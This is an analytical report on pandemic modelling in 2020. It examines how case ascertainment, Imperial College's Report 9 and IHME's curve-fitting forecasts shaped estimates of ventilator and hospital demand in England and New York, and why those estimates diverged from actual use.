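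| | Ascertainment rate 10% | Ascertainment rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 890,000 | 890,000 |
| Reported cases | 89,000 | 445,000 |
| Hospital admissions | 17,800 | 89,000 |
| Infection hospitalisation ratio | 2% | 10% |

Early case counts look the same in both columns because fifty reported cases today could be a tenth of 500 new infections or half of 100. Daily admissions also look the same, since they are a fifth of reported cases in both. The city with the lower ascertainment rate is further into its epidemic. At a growth rate of 0.10 a day, having five times as many infections puts it log(5)/0.10, or about 16 days, ahead. Its admissions therefore peak about 16 days earlier, at a fifth of the other city's height.

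A planner who buys ventilators for the city in the right-hand column, but whose city matches the left-hand column, will buy five times too many. The opposite mistake leaves four in five patients without a bed. A forecast for next week would be correct in both cities, so it can't help the planner tell which mistake they are about to make.

### What surveys and priors can repair

A seroprevalence survey can provide the information the planner lacks. It tests a random sample of people for antibodies, which show past infection whether or not anyone reported it. Dividing reported cases by the estimated number of infections gives the ascertainment rate, and dividing admissions by the estimated number of infections gives the infection hospitalisation ratio.

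Bergström and colleagues tested the idea on 100 simulated outbreaks in a population of 10,000, with a true R0 of 1.9. A survey of 1,000 people before the outbreak, to measure prior immunity, gave a mean R0 estimate of 1.898 with a standard deviation of 0.091. A survey of the same size at the peak, to measure the share of current infections that were reported, gave a mean of 1.884 with a standard deviation of 0.274. The second estimate is less precise because a random sample contains few people who are infectious on any one day. Both results depend on having case data from the entire outbreak and on the share of infections reported staying constant.

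Neither condition held in Wuhan. Multiplied together, the three estimates from Tsang and colleagues imply that the detected share rose more than 80-fold within a few weeks. A single survey at the end of February would have given an average over that period, dominated by the most recent and most numerous cases, and would have provided little information about January. Bergström and colleagues suggest that when reporting changes, several surveys would probably be needed during an outbreak.

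Surveys are also least reliable early in an epidemic, when planners most need them. Suppose the city of one million has 2,000 reported cases so far. If the ascertainment rate is 10%, 2% of residents have been infected; if it is 50%, only 0.4% have. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 people with antibodies at the 10% rate and 4 at the 50% rate. If the test also gives false positives for 1% of uninfected people, the total positives rise to about 30 and 14. But with a false-positive rate of 2.6%, the 50% ascertainment rate would also produce about 30 positives, and few laboratories know a new test's error rate that precisely. Antibodies also take time to appear after infection, so a survey describes the epidemic as it was some weeks earlier. These surveys also can't separate the latent period from the infectious period.

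Priors can do that when they come from real observations. Contact tracing and studies of travellers measure incubation periods directly, and Raimúndez and colleagues needed such a measurement to get a workable fit for Wuhan. A prior on the ascertainment rate in early 2020 rested on much less evidence. *Understanding Unreported Cases in the COVID-19 Epidemic Outbreak in Wuhan, China* presents a model that takes the reported fraction and two durations as inputs, and acknowledges that its predictions depend on valid values for all three. SAPHIRE, another model applied to Wuhan, uses an assumed ascertainment rate for the start of the outbreak. *COVID-19 PREDICTION IN SOUTH AFRICA* found that SAPHIRE predicted reported cases better than two rival models, but that its estimates of unreported infections shifted with the assumed rate.

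When the case counts cannot shift a parameter's estimate away from its prior, it is useful to run the model again with a different prior. In the city above, models with priors centred on 10% and 50% would fit the first month of cases equally well but forecast 17,800 and 89,000 admissions, respectively. A planner who sees both forecasts at least knows to fund a survey next.

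## England, spring 2020: estimating how many ventilators would be needed

In the first half of February 2020, analysts at NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, used Chinese rates of infection, hospital admission and ventilation to estimate that 59,000 patients would be on ventilators at the peak. Nobody knew how many ventilators English hospitals had, because each hospital trust bought its own. Pritchard (2024), then chief executive of NHS England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a survey begun on 27 February found 7,357. That total included children's ventilators and machines meant for ambulances and operating theatres.

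The estimate then rose to 138,000 before falling below 10,000. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported actual use in *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). Around the peak, on 14 April, COVID-19 patients occupied 2,849 ventilator beds in England, other patients occupied 1,031, and 2,938 were empty.

### From 59,000 to 6,200

| Date in 2020 | Ventilated beds | Case considered | Multiple of 2,849 |
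|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 59,000 | uncontrolled epidemic, early Chinese data | 21 |
| 27 February to 1 March | 90,000 | reasonable worst case | 32 |
| by 17 March | 138,000 | worst case with no controls | 48 |
| by 17 March | 11,300 | worst case with isolation, quarantine and distancing | 4.0 |
| 24 March | 17,500 | worst case for 13 April | 6.1 |
| 26 March | 4,900 | intensive care beds, week of 13 April, poor compliance | 1.7 |
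| early April | 2,200 or 4,000 | good or poor compliance, fitted to hospital data | 0.8 or 1.4 |
| 8 April | 6,200 | revised estimate | 2.2 |

Most of these numbers come from reasonable worst-case scenarios, which describe a severe but plausible outcome, not the one planners think most likely. The government directed NHS England to use these scenarios, according to its chief financial officer (Kelly, 2025).

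Officials disagree about where the 90,000 figure came from. In Pritchard's account, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers, agreed a new worst case on 27 February. A workshop on 1 March refined it by agreeing on common values for the share of infected people who would need hospital treatment, the share of those who would need critical care, and the share who would die. But Matthew Style, a director general at the health department, told the Inquiry that the figure rested on November 2018 planning assumptions for an influenza pandemic.

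Pritchard's account seems more likely. Style also describes a 2017/18 paper on pandemic influenza that put the health service's maximum at 7,000 ventilated beds, and says planners saw no need for more. It is hard to see how the same planning could have produced a demand for 90,000. Perhaps SAGE combined part of the influenza scenario, such as the share of people infected, with the severity of COVID-19, but neither witness says so.

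In *First Witness Statement of Chris Stirling* (Stirling, 2025), the director of the ventilator programme recalls that he was told how many ventilators would be needed, usually by word of mouth, but never saw the modelling behind the figures. On 6 March his team asked professional modellers for a separate estimate. He expected a much lower number and was shocked when it closely matched the official one. The match is weaker evidence for the official estimate than it seems, because anyone modelling the disease that week relied on much the same reports from China.

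The 138,000 figure came from a newer model in which a higher proportion of hospital patients needed ventilation. The same model gave peaks between 2,400 and 11,300 if 75% of people complied with social distancing, depending on the other measures. NHS England used 11,300 as its main planning scenario. The 24 March figure of 17,500 was lower than 90,000 but higher than the 11,300 that planners had been using a week earlier. The increase was probably due to London, where cases were doubling every three days.

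Old estimates also continued to circulate. On 26 March SAGE supplied a worst case that assumed poor public compliance, with 4,900 intensive care beds occupied in the week of 13 April. The next day, Style says, the Cabinet Office sent out slides that still showed a demand for 17,500 ventilators by mid-April. A paper for NHS England's incident board on 1 April forecast 22,000 critical care patients at the peak, including patients not on a ventilator.

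By then hospitals had sent in about three weeks of daily returns, and modellers could fit their scenarios to English patients. With data up to 1 April, the scenario with good compliance peaked at 2,200 ventilated beds in the second week of April, and the one with poor compliance peaked at about 4,000 in early May. The good-compliance scenario had the timing right, but its peak was 23% too low. The 6,200 figure of 8 April appears in WiredGov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response* (2020), which carries a statement from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. That figure is higher than the peaks of both fitted scenarios, so it presumably included a margin for a worse outcome.

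### How Imperial College calibrated Report 9

Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which became known as Report 9, on 16 March 2020. Their model, later called CovidSim, had started as a simulation of influenza. It follows individual simulated people through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community, rather than moving groups between compartments as an SEIR model does.

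Ferguson and colleagues took most of their inputs from other work. They set R0 at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed a mean generation time of 6.5 days. They used Chinese data, adjusted for the ages of the British population, to estimate that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital care and 0.9% would die. They assumed, based on early reports by clinicians in Britain, China and Italy, that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care, meaning a ventilator or a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

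The team fitted the model to one piece of British data, the roughly 20 deaths recorded by 14 March. They introduced infections into the simulated country from early January, at a rate that doubled every five days, and adjusted the number until the model reproduced those deaths. Such a small count has a chance error of about 22%, but at that growth rate an error of this size shifts the timing of the simulated epidemic by less than two days. The assumed growth rate mattered far more, because people who die today caught the virus about 20 days ago, and the growth rate determines the model's estimate of how many others have caught it since.

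With an infection fatality ratio of 0.9%, one death implies that 111 people were infected 20 days earlier. The table shows the resulting estimates for two doubling times, with the reproduction number calculated as R = exp(rT). The last row starts from a hypothetical 172 ventilated patients on 24 March.

| | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| R0, with a generation time of 6.5 days | 2.5 | 4.5 |
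| New infections today for each death today | about 1,800 | about 11,000 |
| Ventilated patients on 13 April, if growth continues | 2,750 | 17,500 |

Two modellers with the same death count could therefore differ six-fold in their estimates of that day's new infections. If infections were doubling every three days, as the London data suggested, Report 9 placed Britain at much too early a stage of its epidemic.

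Report 9 projected that 81% of the population would be infected if there were no controls. It assumed that 4.4% of infected people would be hospitalised and that 30% of those would need critical care. For England's population of about 56 million, that gives 56 million × 0.81 × 0.044 × 0.3, or about 600,000 critical care patients. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each would spend ten days in intensive care, for a total of 6 million bed-days. NHS England's estimated peak without controls was 138,000 beds, which would provide that total in about 43 days if they were all full. That is plausible for an epidemic that rises and falls over about three months. The result is proportional to each input, so halving the 30% would halve the peak.

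NHS England ran its own demand model on Imperial's assumptions, and Style gives two of its results. With home isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine of their households, wider social distancing and school closures, demand peaked at between 2,000 and 3,000 ventilators by the end of the first month and fell to almost nothing after three months. With only home isolation and household quarantine, demand passed 70,000 ventilators between the second and third months.

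Those two results share the same calibration. They differ at least 23-fold because the modellers assumed people would behave differently in each. In Report 9, they assumed social distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75% and contacts at work by 25%, but raise contacts at home by 25%. Britain had never tried such measures, so Ferguson and colleagues had no British data to check these values against.

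### Later tests of the Imperial code

After the code for Report 9 was released in the spring of 2020, critics attacked its quality, and some doubted that anyone could reproduce the published results. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the code that June and obtained the report's main findings. His rerun confirmed that the code worked as described, but did not test whether the inputs were right.

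Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran the code and compared its output with what had happened since. They concluded that it would have forecast the first wave well with an R0 of about 3.5. By the simple formula, an R0 of 3.5 gives a doubling time of 3.6 days, while Report 9's R0 of 2.4 gives 5.1 days. They chose 3.5 after seeing the data, so they calibrated the model rather than validated it. Their result still suggests that the model's structure was adequate for the first wave and that the main fault was an input taken from Wuhan.

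Growth measured in Wuhan, under the testing regime there, was a poor guide to growth in London, and better Wuhan data would not have helped. When Tsang and colleagues corrected for China's changing case definitions, their estimates of R0 fell. Using those lower estimates would have taken Report 9 further from what happened in Britain.

Rice and colleagues also found that adding school closures to the other measures would lower the first peak but could raise total deaths in the long run, because more people would remain susceptible when the measures ended. This finding supports keeping equipment in reserve after a mild first wave.

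*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) identified the 19 of the code's 940 parameters that most affected its output and varied them together over plausible ranges. The uncertainty in the output was up to three times that in the inputs, so inputs known to within 20% could leave a prediction uncertain by 60%. The simulations also matched the observed data poorly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that varying the parameters did not capture all the uncertainty, because some came from the model's structure and the choice of scenario.

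The two studies are compatible, because a model can match an epidemic once someone has chosen the right R0 and still have given very uncertain forecasts before that. Report 9 showed results for several values of R0 and several policies, but it gave no prediction interval for the number of beds. Readers could see that policy mattered a great deal, but not how far off the estimate for any one policy might be.

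### Why the estimate fell

Changed behaviour explains most of the fall in the estimates. The same model produced both figures, 138,000 and 11,300, in the same week without new data, and the 12-fold difference is the assumed effect of isolation, quarantine and distancing. After the lockdown of 23 March, the scenario of an uncontrolled epidemic no longer applied to England.

The worst-case estimate rose from 59,000 to 138,000 ventilators as evidence accumulated, and reports that the epidemic was doubling every three days seem to have raised the planning figure again in late March. Only the daily hospital returns, which began on 13 March, brought it down. Pritchard says concern about three-day doubling eased once modellers had a reasonable run of these returns.

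However, the returns cannot show why growth was slowing. Patients reached hospital about ten days after infection on average, so admissions up to 1 April mostly reflect infections up to about 22 March, the day before the lockdown. Either people had already begun to keep apart, or the early estimate of the doubling time was too short, perhaps because hospitals were detecting more of the infected patients they already had. The modellers still had to assume what effect the lockdown would have, so they fitted two scenarios.

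Clinical practice also changed as doctors learned that many patients did well with continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), in which a machine pushes oxygen through a tight mask while the patient stays awake. Moonesinghe (2025), NHS England's clinical director for critical care, dates a proposal for a rapidly manufactured CPAP device to around 22 March. Pritchard says that by the autumn, other treatments were keeping many patients from needing a ventilator.

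A rough calculation limits how much this can have contributed by April. Report 9 assumed that critical care patients would stay 16 days, ten of them in intensive care, and that other patients would stay eight days. With 30% needing critical care, the share of occupied beds in intensive care on an average day is

(0.3 × 10) / (0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 8) = 0.29.

At the April peak, the health service was caring for about 19,000 COVID-19 patients a day, of whom 2,849 (15%) were on ventilators. The assumed share, 30%, was about twice that. Part of the gap may be due to the use of CPAP instead of ventilators. The rest could have arisen because doctors did not ventilate frail patients they thought unlikely to survive it, because lengths of stay differed from the assumption, or because 30% was too high from the start. Whatever the causes, this twofold gap is small compared with the 12-fold effect of behaviour.

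The 2,849 figure also measures use, not need. NHS England knows of no patient who went without a ventilator for lack of a machine, but Kelly adds that it cannot say whether individual clinicians changed their normal practice because of the pressure they faced or expected. If some clinicians ventilated fewer patients as a result, need was higher than the number of occupied beds suggests. With 2,938 beds empty across England, though, it seems very unlikely that need was several times higher.

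### Orders and targets

The size of the estimates influenced orders less than one would expect. In oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Stirling said that every number he heard was so far above capacity that he had to try every source of supply, and that seeing the models would not have changed what he did. Even the estimate of 11,300 was well above the 7,357 machines in the survey. The first estimates low enough to suggest buying less came at the end of March and in early April.

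The health department placed roughly nine-tenths of its orders for mechanical ventilators before anyone had fitted a model to the hospital data of early April. Its programme started on 3 March, and by 13 March it had taken all the mechanical ventilators that established suppliers could offer. It then turned to manufacturers overseas, mainly in China. Style says that by 30 March the department had 10,221 ventilators on order; it eventually bought about 11,100.

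The Cabinet Office ran a separate scheme, the ventilator challenge, which asked British manufacturers to build ventilators. A high forecast affected the design as well as the quantity. Moonesinghe says the first specification assumed thousands would be needed within two to three weeks, which left time only for a very basic device. As expected demand fell and doctors learned more about the disease, her panel could ask for better machines, and the medicines regulator revised the specification several times. The National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office spent £113 million on designs, components and factory capacity for ventilators it did not buy, because they were not viable or not needed.

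Few of the new machines arrived in time for the first peak. In the week of 13 April the health service across the UK had about 10,900 mechanical ventilators. About 1,200 of these were on loan from private hospitals, 400 were new purchases and 200 came from the ventilator challenge.

On 15 April, just after the peak, the government formally adopted targets of 18,000 ventilators by the end of April and 30,000 by the end of June. It set them far above current demand to cover differences between regions and a possible second wave. It had about 11,500 ventilators at the end of April and 24,000 at the end of June, and passed 30,000 around 3 August.

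The larger target predates the formal decision. Style dates it to 13 March, and Stirling says the models informed the target but did not determine it. Officials wanted a number small enough to avoid unnecessary panic and large enough to persuade manufacturers and the public that the government was serious. On 15 March, Moonesinghe saw modelling with a worst case of at least 30,000 patients on invasive ventilation, but if Style's date is right, the target came first.

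The two programmes cost £569 million in total. The health department's cost £292 million, including £45 million for other oxygen equipment, and the Cabinet Office's cost £277 million. In *Module 5 Report*, the Inquiry's account of pandemic purchasing, Hallett (2026) reports that the UK's governments together spent about £700 million on ventilators up to June 2022.

By mid-September 2020, hospitals had received only about 2,150 of the ventilators acquired through the programmes, and most of the others were in warehouses. The second wave did not come close to using up the reserve. According to Style's figures, from August 2020 to early April 2021 COVID-19 patients occupied an average of 1,194 mechanically ventilated beds, and the highest daily total for all patients was 6,664.

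### Judging a worst-case scenario

The 2,849 beds can neither confirm nor refute the estimate of 90,000, because that estimate was for an uncontrolled epidemic, which never took place. Kelly says that scenarios outline possible developments and depend on their assumptions. Emily Lawson, NHS England's chief commercial officer, made a similar point in the Public Accounts Committee's *COVID-19* (2020), a transcript of evidence, when she described the February and March figures as reasonable worst cases. On this view, an outcome below the worst case is no surprise.

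The Public Accounts Committee recognised the 26,000 extra ventilators as a significant achievement, but said that the government had been underprepared, had lost a crucial month, and had set targets that "were not effectively calibrated to need". Its chair, Meg Hillier, said that enough ventilators had been available more by luck than by design. The National Audit Office's *Increasing ventilator capacity in response to COVID-19* was less critical. In it, the office's head, Gareth Davies, credited the government with moving fast to obtain the ventilators it expected to need. He noted that far fewer were needed in the first wave, which left a stockpile that might be needed in later peaks. The auditors also judged that the Cabinet Office took reasonable steps to control costs, given its decision to prioritise speed.

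Kelly's defence is right about the 90,000 but does not apply to every number in the sequence, because England went on to meet the conditions of some scenarios. The NHS model, using Imperial's assumptions, predicted a need for 2,000 to 3,000 ventilators under strict measures with schools closed, and the outcome was 2,849. However, the assumed growth was too slow and the assumed share of patients on ventilators was about twice the observed share, and these two errors probably offset each other.

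The planning figure of 17,500 is harder to defend. It was made the day after the lockdown began, for a date less than three weeks away. Two days later, SAGE's own scenario for poor compliance was less than a third as high. The figure was reasonable if the number of patients kept doubling every three days, but by late March planners could check that assumption against hospital returns.

Evaluators cannot tell from a single outcome whether a worst-case scenario was too extreme unless the modellers said how likely it was. If modellers state a probability, evaluators can collect many such scenarios and count how often the actual outcome exceeded them, as they do when checking the coverage of prediction intervals. The English estimates did not include this probability, which ventilator buyers need.

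Suppose a ventilator costs £20,000 and, over a month-long peak, treats three patients for ten days each, half of whom survive only because of it. If the government would pay £200,000 to save a life, a machine that patients need is worth £300,000. The government should then keep ordering until the chance that anyone will need the next machine falls to about 7%. Nobody could tell from the official scenarios whether the 90,000th ventilator had a 7% chance of being used or a 0.1% chance. The calculation also assumes that staff are available to operate the machine. Pritchard says that the health service could buy more beds but could not use them without clinical staff, whom it could not fully train quickly, so the number of trained nurses capped useful orders at a level below all the early estimates.

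## The IHME forecasts of American hospital demand, spring 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington first built its COVID-19 model to help the university's four hospitals plan. On 26 March 2020 it published forecasts for every American state, covering deaths, hospital beds, intensive care beds and ventilators for the next four months. The White House was soon using them. On 31 March its coronavirus coordinator, Deborah Birx, said that IHME's director, Christopher Murray, was applying what he saw in New York and New Jersey to other states (Michigan Public, 2020).

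For IHME's first model, the team fitted a curve to reported deaths, extended it, and calculated hospital demand from the result. They chose deaths over cases because tests were scarce. Unlike Imperial College's Report 9, which simulated how people infect each other, the model included no infections and no reproduction number.

### A bell curve for each state

The model assumed that cumulative deaths per head in each state follow an S-shaped curve:

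D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here t is the number of days since the state's death rate passed 0.31 per million, and erf is the error function, which climbs from −1 to 1. The slope of this curve gives daily deaths, which form a bell:

d(t) = (pα/√π) × exp(−α²(t − β)²)

The parameter p is the total death rate once the wave is over, β is the day of the peak, and α sets how narrow the bell is. Doubling α with p unchanged makes the wave half as long and its peak twice as high.

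As with Wuhan's early case counts, a few weeks of rising deaths cannot determine all three. IHME therefore also used data from Wuhan, the only place where daily deaths had already peaked. For each state, the team counted the days between reaching the 0.31 threshold and the orders to close schools, close businesses, stay at home and restrict travel. A day with one of these orders in force counted as two-thirds of a day's delay, a day with two as one-third, and a day with three or four as none. In some versions of the model the peak day depended on this delay, and in others the total death rate did. Both used the relationship seen in Wuhan. The published forecast combined these versions, following the state's own data for the first few days and relying more on Wuhan's for later dates.

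The team assumed that states without all these measures would adopt the rest within a week. Only 27 states had passed the threshold by then, so IHME used case counts to guess when the others would.

### Why the forecast decline was too fast

A bell curve is symmetric, so deaths ten days after the peak equal deaths ten days before it. A modeller who fits the curve before the peak has data only for the left half and assumes that the right half will mirror it.

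Epidemics rarely fall as fast as they rose. If deaths double every three days and the generation time is five days, the formula R = exp(rT) gives an R of 3.2. For deaths to then halve every three days, R would have to drop to 0.32, which takes a 90% cut in transmission. A 75% cut would leave R at about 0.8, and deaths would halve only every 15 days. Wuhan was an exception. Tsang and colleagues estimated that cases there fell after the lockdown at least as fast as they had risen, so a symmetric curve looked reasonable to anyone who had only Wuhan's data.

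IHME's update of 2 April, which Manchester Ink Link reprinted, forecast that New York State's daily deaths would peak at 855 on 10 April and that 16,261 people would die in all. On 10 April, Governor Andrew Cuomo reported 777 deaths, fewer than the day before, and a total of 7,844 so far, according to Rev's *Andrew Cuomo New York COVID-19 Briefing Transcript April 10* (2020). A symmetric curve puts half of all deaths before the peak, or about 8,130 in this forecast. The forecast was nearly right, eight days ahead, about the timing and height of the peak and the number of deaths by then.

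The forecast then failed. A single bell curve with that peak and total gives about 19 deaths on 1 May and almost none by 10 May. Michigan Public (2020) reported that New York had passed 18,000 deaths by 20 April, and more than 30,000 people had died by the summer. New York City added a batch of presumptive deaths in mid-April, which explains part of the gap, but most of it arose because deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen.

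### What a late or batched count does

The curve is also sensitive to the newest counts, which are the least complete. The bell curve is a parabola on a logarithmic scale, so three points determine it. Suppose a state records 5 deaths on day 0, 100 on day 10 and 450 on day 20. The table shows the forecast if the last count is correct, if a fifth of that day's deaths are reported late, and if officials add 90 deaths from earlier days to that count.

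| Count on day 20 | Forecast peak | Deaths on the peak day | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 (a fifth missing) | day 22 | 380 | 7,300 |
| 450 (correct) | day 25 | 550 | 11,200 |
| 540 (90 older deaths added) | day 28 | 810 | 17,800 |

An error of 20% in one count changes the total by −35% or +59%. Late reports make growth seem to slow, which the curve can fit only by peaking early. IHME's forecasts were less fragile because the team fitted all the available days and used information from Wuhan to constrain the peak date. They still changed a good deal. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) noted in *Caution Warranted* that the forecast total for New York rose from 10,243 deaths on 27 March to 15,546 on 30 March.

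The available sources also disagreed on how many people had died each day. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared five series of daily deaths for New York and found large differences. One, a corrected series from Johns Hopkins University, had a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a revision to earlier totals. IHME used the *New York Times* series, which was smoother. All five series also missed some deaths. According to the Empire Center's *A Grim Toll Gets Worse*, New York had about 7,700 more deaths than normal in the week ending 11 April, and the state had attributed 5,226 of them to COVID-19. A constant shortfall lowers p but does not change the shape of the curve.

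### From deaths to beds and ventilators

IHME worked backwards from each forecast death to an admission some days earlier, then added the patients who would survive. The first version assumed 11.1 admissions for every death, based on 509 admissions and 46 deaths in an early CDC report. The model also assumed that about a quarter of admitted patients would need intensive care, and that 54% of those would need a ventilator.

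The ratio of 11.1 admissions per death was much too high. IHME's update of 5 April, reprinted in Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*, used data on 16,352 admissions and 2,908 deaths and cut the ratio to 7.1. By early summer it was about four. In ProPublica's *How America's Hospitals Survived the First Wave of the Coronavirus*, Murray attributes the drop to doctors at first admitting anyone they thought had the disease and later admitting only those who needed at least oxygen.

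Right truncation probably also contributed. The CDC's data ended on 16 March, when many of the 509 patients were still in hospital and some of them would later die. If admissions double every five days and death comes eight days after admission, a true ratio of 4 admissions per death appears as 12.

The table tracks the national forecasts. The team assumed the value of 54 in the first row of the last column. The other values in that column are the forecast number of ventilators divided by the forecast number of intensive care beds.

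| Release | US deaths in the first wave (95% interval) | Hospital beds at the peak | Ventilators at the peak | Ventilators per 100 intensive care patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 (38,242 to 162,106) | 64,175 more than available | 19,481 | 54 |
| 2 April | 93,531 (39,966 to 177,866) | 262,092 | 31,782 | 80 |
| 5 April | 81,766 (49,431 to 136,401) | 140,823 | 18,992 | 65 |
| 17 April | 60,308 (34,063 to 140,381) | 68,884 | 16,545 | 91 |

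The forecast of ventilators rose by 63% in the first week, while the forecast of deaths rose by only 15%. Most of the increase must have come from the share of intensive care patients assumed to need a ventilator. On 5 April the bed forecast fell by 46%, even though the forecast of deaths on the peak day rose from 2,644 to 3,130. The new ratio explains much of that fall, and shorter stays outside intensive care explain more of it. Stays in intensive care lengthened from 8 days to 13, so the forecast of intensive care beds fell by only 26%.

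A hospital manager following these releases could easily have mistaken a change in IHME's assumptions about treatment for a change in the epidemic. IHME's publications also sometimes disagreed with each other. In a press release on 5 April, IHME (2020) put the need at approximately 25,000 ventilators, while the detailed update put it at 18,992.

### New York's requests

On 24 March, two days before IHME published its first forecast, Governor Cuomo said in CNN's *NY Governor Cuomo Gives Update On Coronavirus Response* (2020) that New York had 53,000 hospital beds and 3,000 intensive care beds, and would need 140,000 and about 40,000 within two to three weeks. Its hospitals owned three or four thousand ventilators and the state had procured about 7,000, but it needed at least 30,000 more. IHME's forecast put peak demand for the whole country at 19,481 ventilators.

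Cuomo's forecasters had told him that infections were doubling every three days. New York then had just over 3,000 patients in hospital. If that number had doubled at the same pace, it would have reached 140,000 in 16 or 17 days, so the official figure is about what extending the trend to the expected peak would give. In fact the number of patients peaked at 18,825 on 12 April (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2022), having doubled on average every seven or eight days.

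| Projection for New York State | Beds | Ventilators | Beds as a multiple of 18,825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathaniel Hupert of Cornell, before mid-March | 13,800 to 61,000 | – | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| State, 22 March | 110,000 | – | 5.8 |
| State, 24 March | 140,000 | 30,000 more | 7.4 |
| McKinsey, 1 April, little distancing | 110,000 | 37,000 | 5.8 |
| McKinsey, 1 April, high compliance | 75,000 | 25,000 | 4.0 |
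| IHME, as Cuomo cited it on 10 April | 73,000 | – | 3.9 |

The table's figure for the higher scenario from McKinsey, a consulting firm, comes from Courthouse News. Notes of the same briefing in *Archive* (2020), a page of New York health resources, give 34,000 ventilators for that scenario and are the source of the 25,000 for the lower one. Hupert shared his range with state officials, and it was the only projection in the table that included the actual outcome.

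Ventilator use is harder to estimate. On 4 April about 15,000 people were in hospital and 4,000 in intensive care, according to Rev's *Andrew Cuomo COVID-19 Briefing Transcript April 4* (2020). If the same share needed intensive care at the peak, there would have been about 5,000 intensive care patients, not all of them on ventilators. The ventilators the state owned or had procured by 24 March would probably have been enough, though several hospitals ran short of staff, drugs and beds.

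Cuomo explained the gap on 10 April by saying that the forecasters could not have known how many people would obey the rules, and that compliance had been higher than they assumed. This reasonably explains the 140,000 figure but not IHME's 73,000, because IHME had assumed strict distancing from the start and its forecast of peak deaths was close. Nearly all of the fourfold error must have come from converting deaths to beds.

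IHME's forecasts of intensive care use in New York were at first too high and later too low. Chin and colleagues found that the forecasts made between 25 and 31 March for 1 April were far too high, with the true number falling outside intervals 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April the forecasts were too low, and late in the month the model predicted that no COVID-19 patients would be in intensive care by mid-May. The model would overestimate early use if it assumed too many admissions per death, and would underestimate later use if its death curve fell too quickly.

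New York State kept buying equipment. It spent $166 million on 8,555 ventilators that hospitals never used, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York spent $250M on unused ventilators, X-ray machines amid COVID-19*. *Audit finds New York's $453 million medical equipment stockpile mostly unused* (Iversen, 2025) reports that a state audit covered 247,343 pieces of equipment bought for $452.8 million, and that hospitals used three of them during the pandemic. CNN (2020) reported that the federal government ordered 30,000 ventilators from General Motors on 8 April for delivery by the end of August. IHME expected the peak a week after the order, so most of those ventilators could not have helped with it.

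Expecting too many patients had consequences beyond wasted money. Under a New York State directive of 25 March, hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes to free beds. Chin and colleagues call this a major mistake and note that over 5,800 people died in the state's nursing homes, although they do not estimate how many of those deaths the directive caused. The state had several projections that week, most of them higher than IHME's, so the directive can't be blamed mainly on one model.

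### How often the intervals missed

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared IHME's next-day forecasts of deaths with the deaths each state reported. If the 95% intervals had been sound, reported deaths would have fallen outside them in about 5% of states.

| Forecast for | Inside the interval | Fewer deaths than the interval | More deaths than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
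| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April (revised model) | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 May (major revision) | 45% | 47% | 8% |

In the first four days, the outcome fell outside the forecast interval in between 51% and 76% of states. (The paper's discussion section gives 49% to 73%, apparently by mistake.) Forecasts did not improve as the day being forecast approached. For 1 April, the interval published three days ahead contained the outcome in 43% of states, and the one published the day before did so in only 24%.

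The way IHME calculated its intervals can explain this. In the first release, it calculated uncertainty from its estimates of the curve's parameters and from differences between places, but did not add the scatter of daily reports, as an observation model would. The intervals therefore described where the smooth curve might lie, and they were narrowest close to the data, where day-to-day noise matters most. The switch from forecasting too many deaths on 30 March to too few on 31 March also fits this explanation, because 30 March was a Monday, when weekend reporting delays depress the count, and 31 March was a Tuesday.

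The result shows convincingly that planners should not have treated these as prediction intervals for daily deaths, but it is weaker evidence about a hospital's needs two weeks ahead. A week after the first release, IHME checked its forecast and found that national deaths had followed it closely. This is compatible with poor coverage in the states, because much of the noise cancels in a national sum.

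On 5 April IHME began to base its intervals on the model's errors in predicting data withheld from it. This form of validation was an improvement, but the intervals became very wide. In the April forecasts for New York that Chin and colleagues examined, they ran from roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day and still contained only 74% of outcomes. Marchant and colleagues found no gain in the accuracy of the central forecasts.

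Murray conceded in April that IHME could not predict the peak in fast-growing epidemics as accurately as it had said. He told planners to watch the upper bound. IHME's range for New York's peak day was then 147 to 2,678 deaths, so a hospital that followed this advice would have prepared for about three times the real peak.

### The critics and IHME's replies

Jewell and colleagues also thought that the upper bound was unsafe to rely on. IHME's forecasts implied that fewer than 5% of people would catch the virus in the first wave, and the interval described uncertainty within that scenario, so deaths could go well above the upper bound if controls failed. They compared the method to Farr's law, the old idea that epidemics rise and fall along a normal curve, and objected that a statistical model that doesn't represent transmission can't produce a second wave.

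Jewell and colleagues also doubted that places whose deaths had already peaked were a good template for the rest, because those places had likely controlled the virus best. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely. Adding more places as their deaths peaked would reduce this bias only slowly. The researchers concluded that the model might be reliable only in the short term and that hospitals would do better to forecast demand from their own patients' records.

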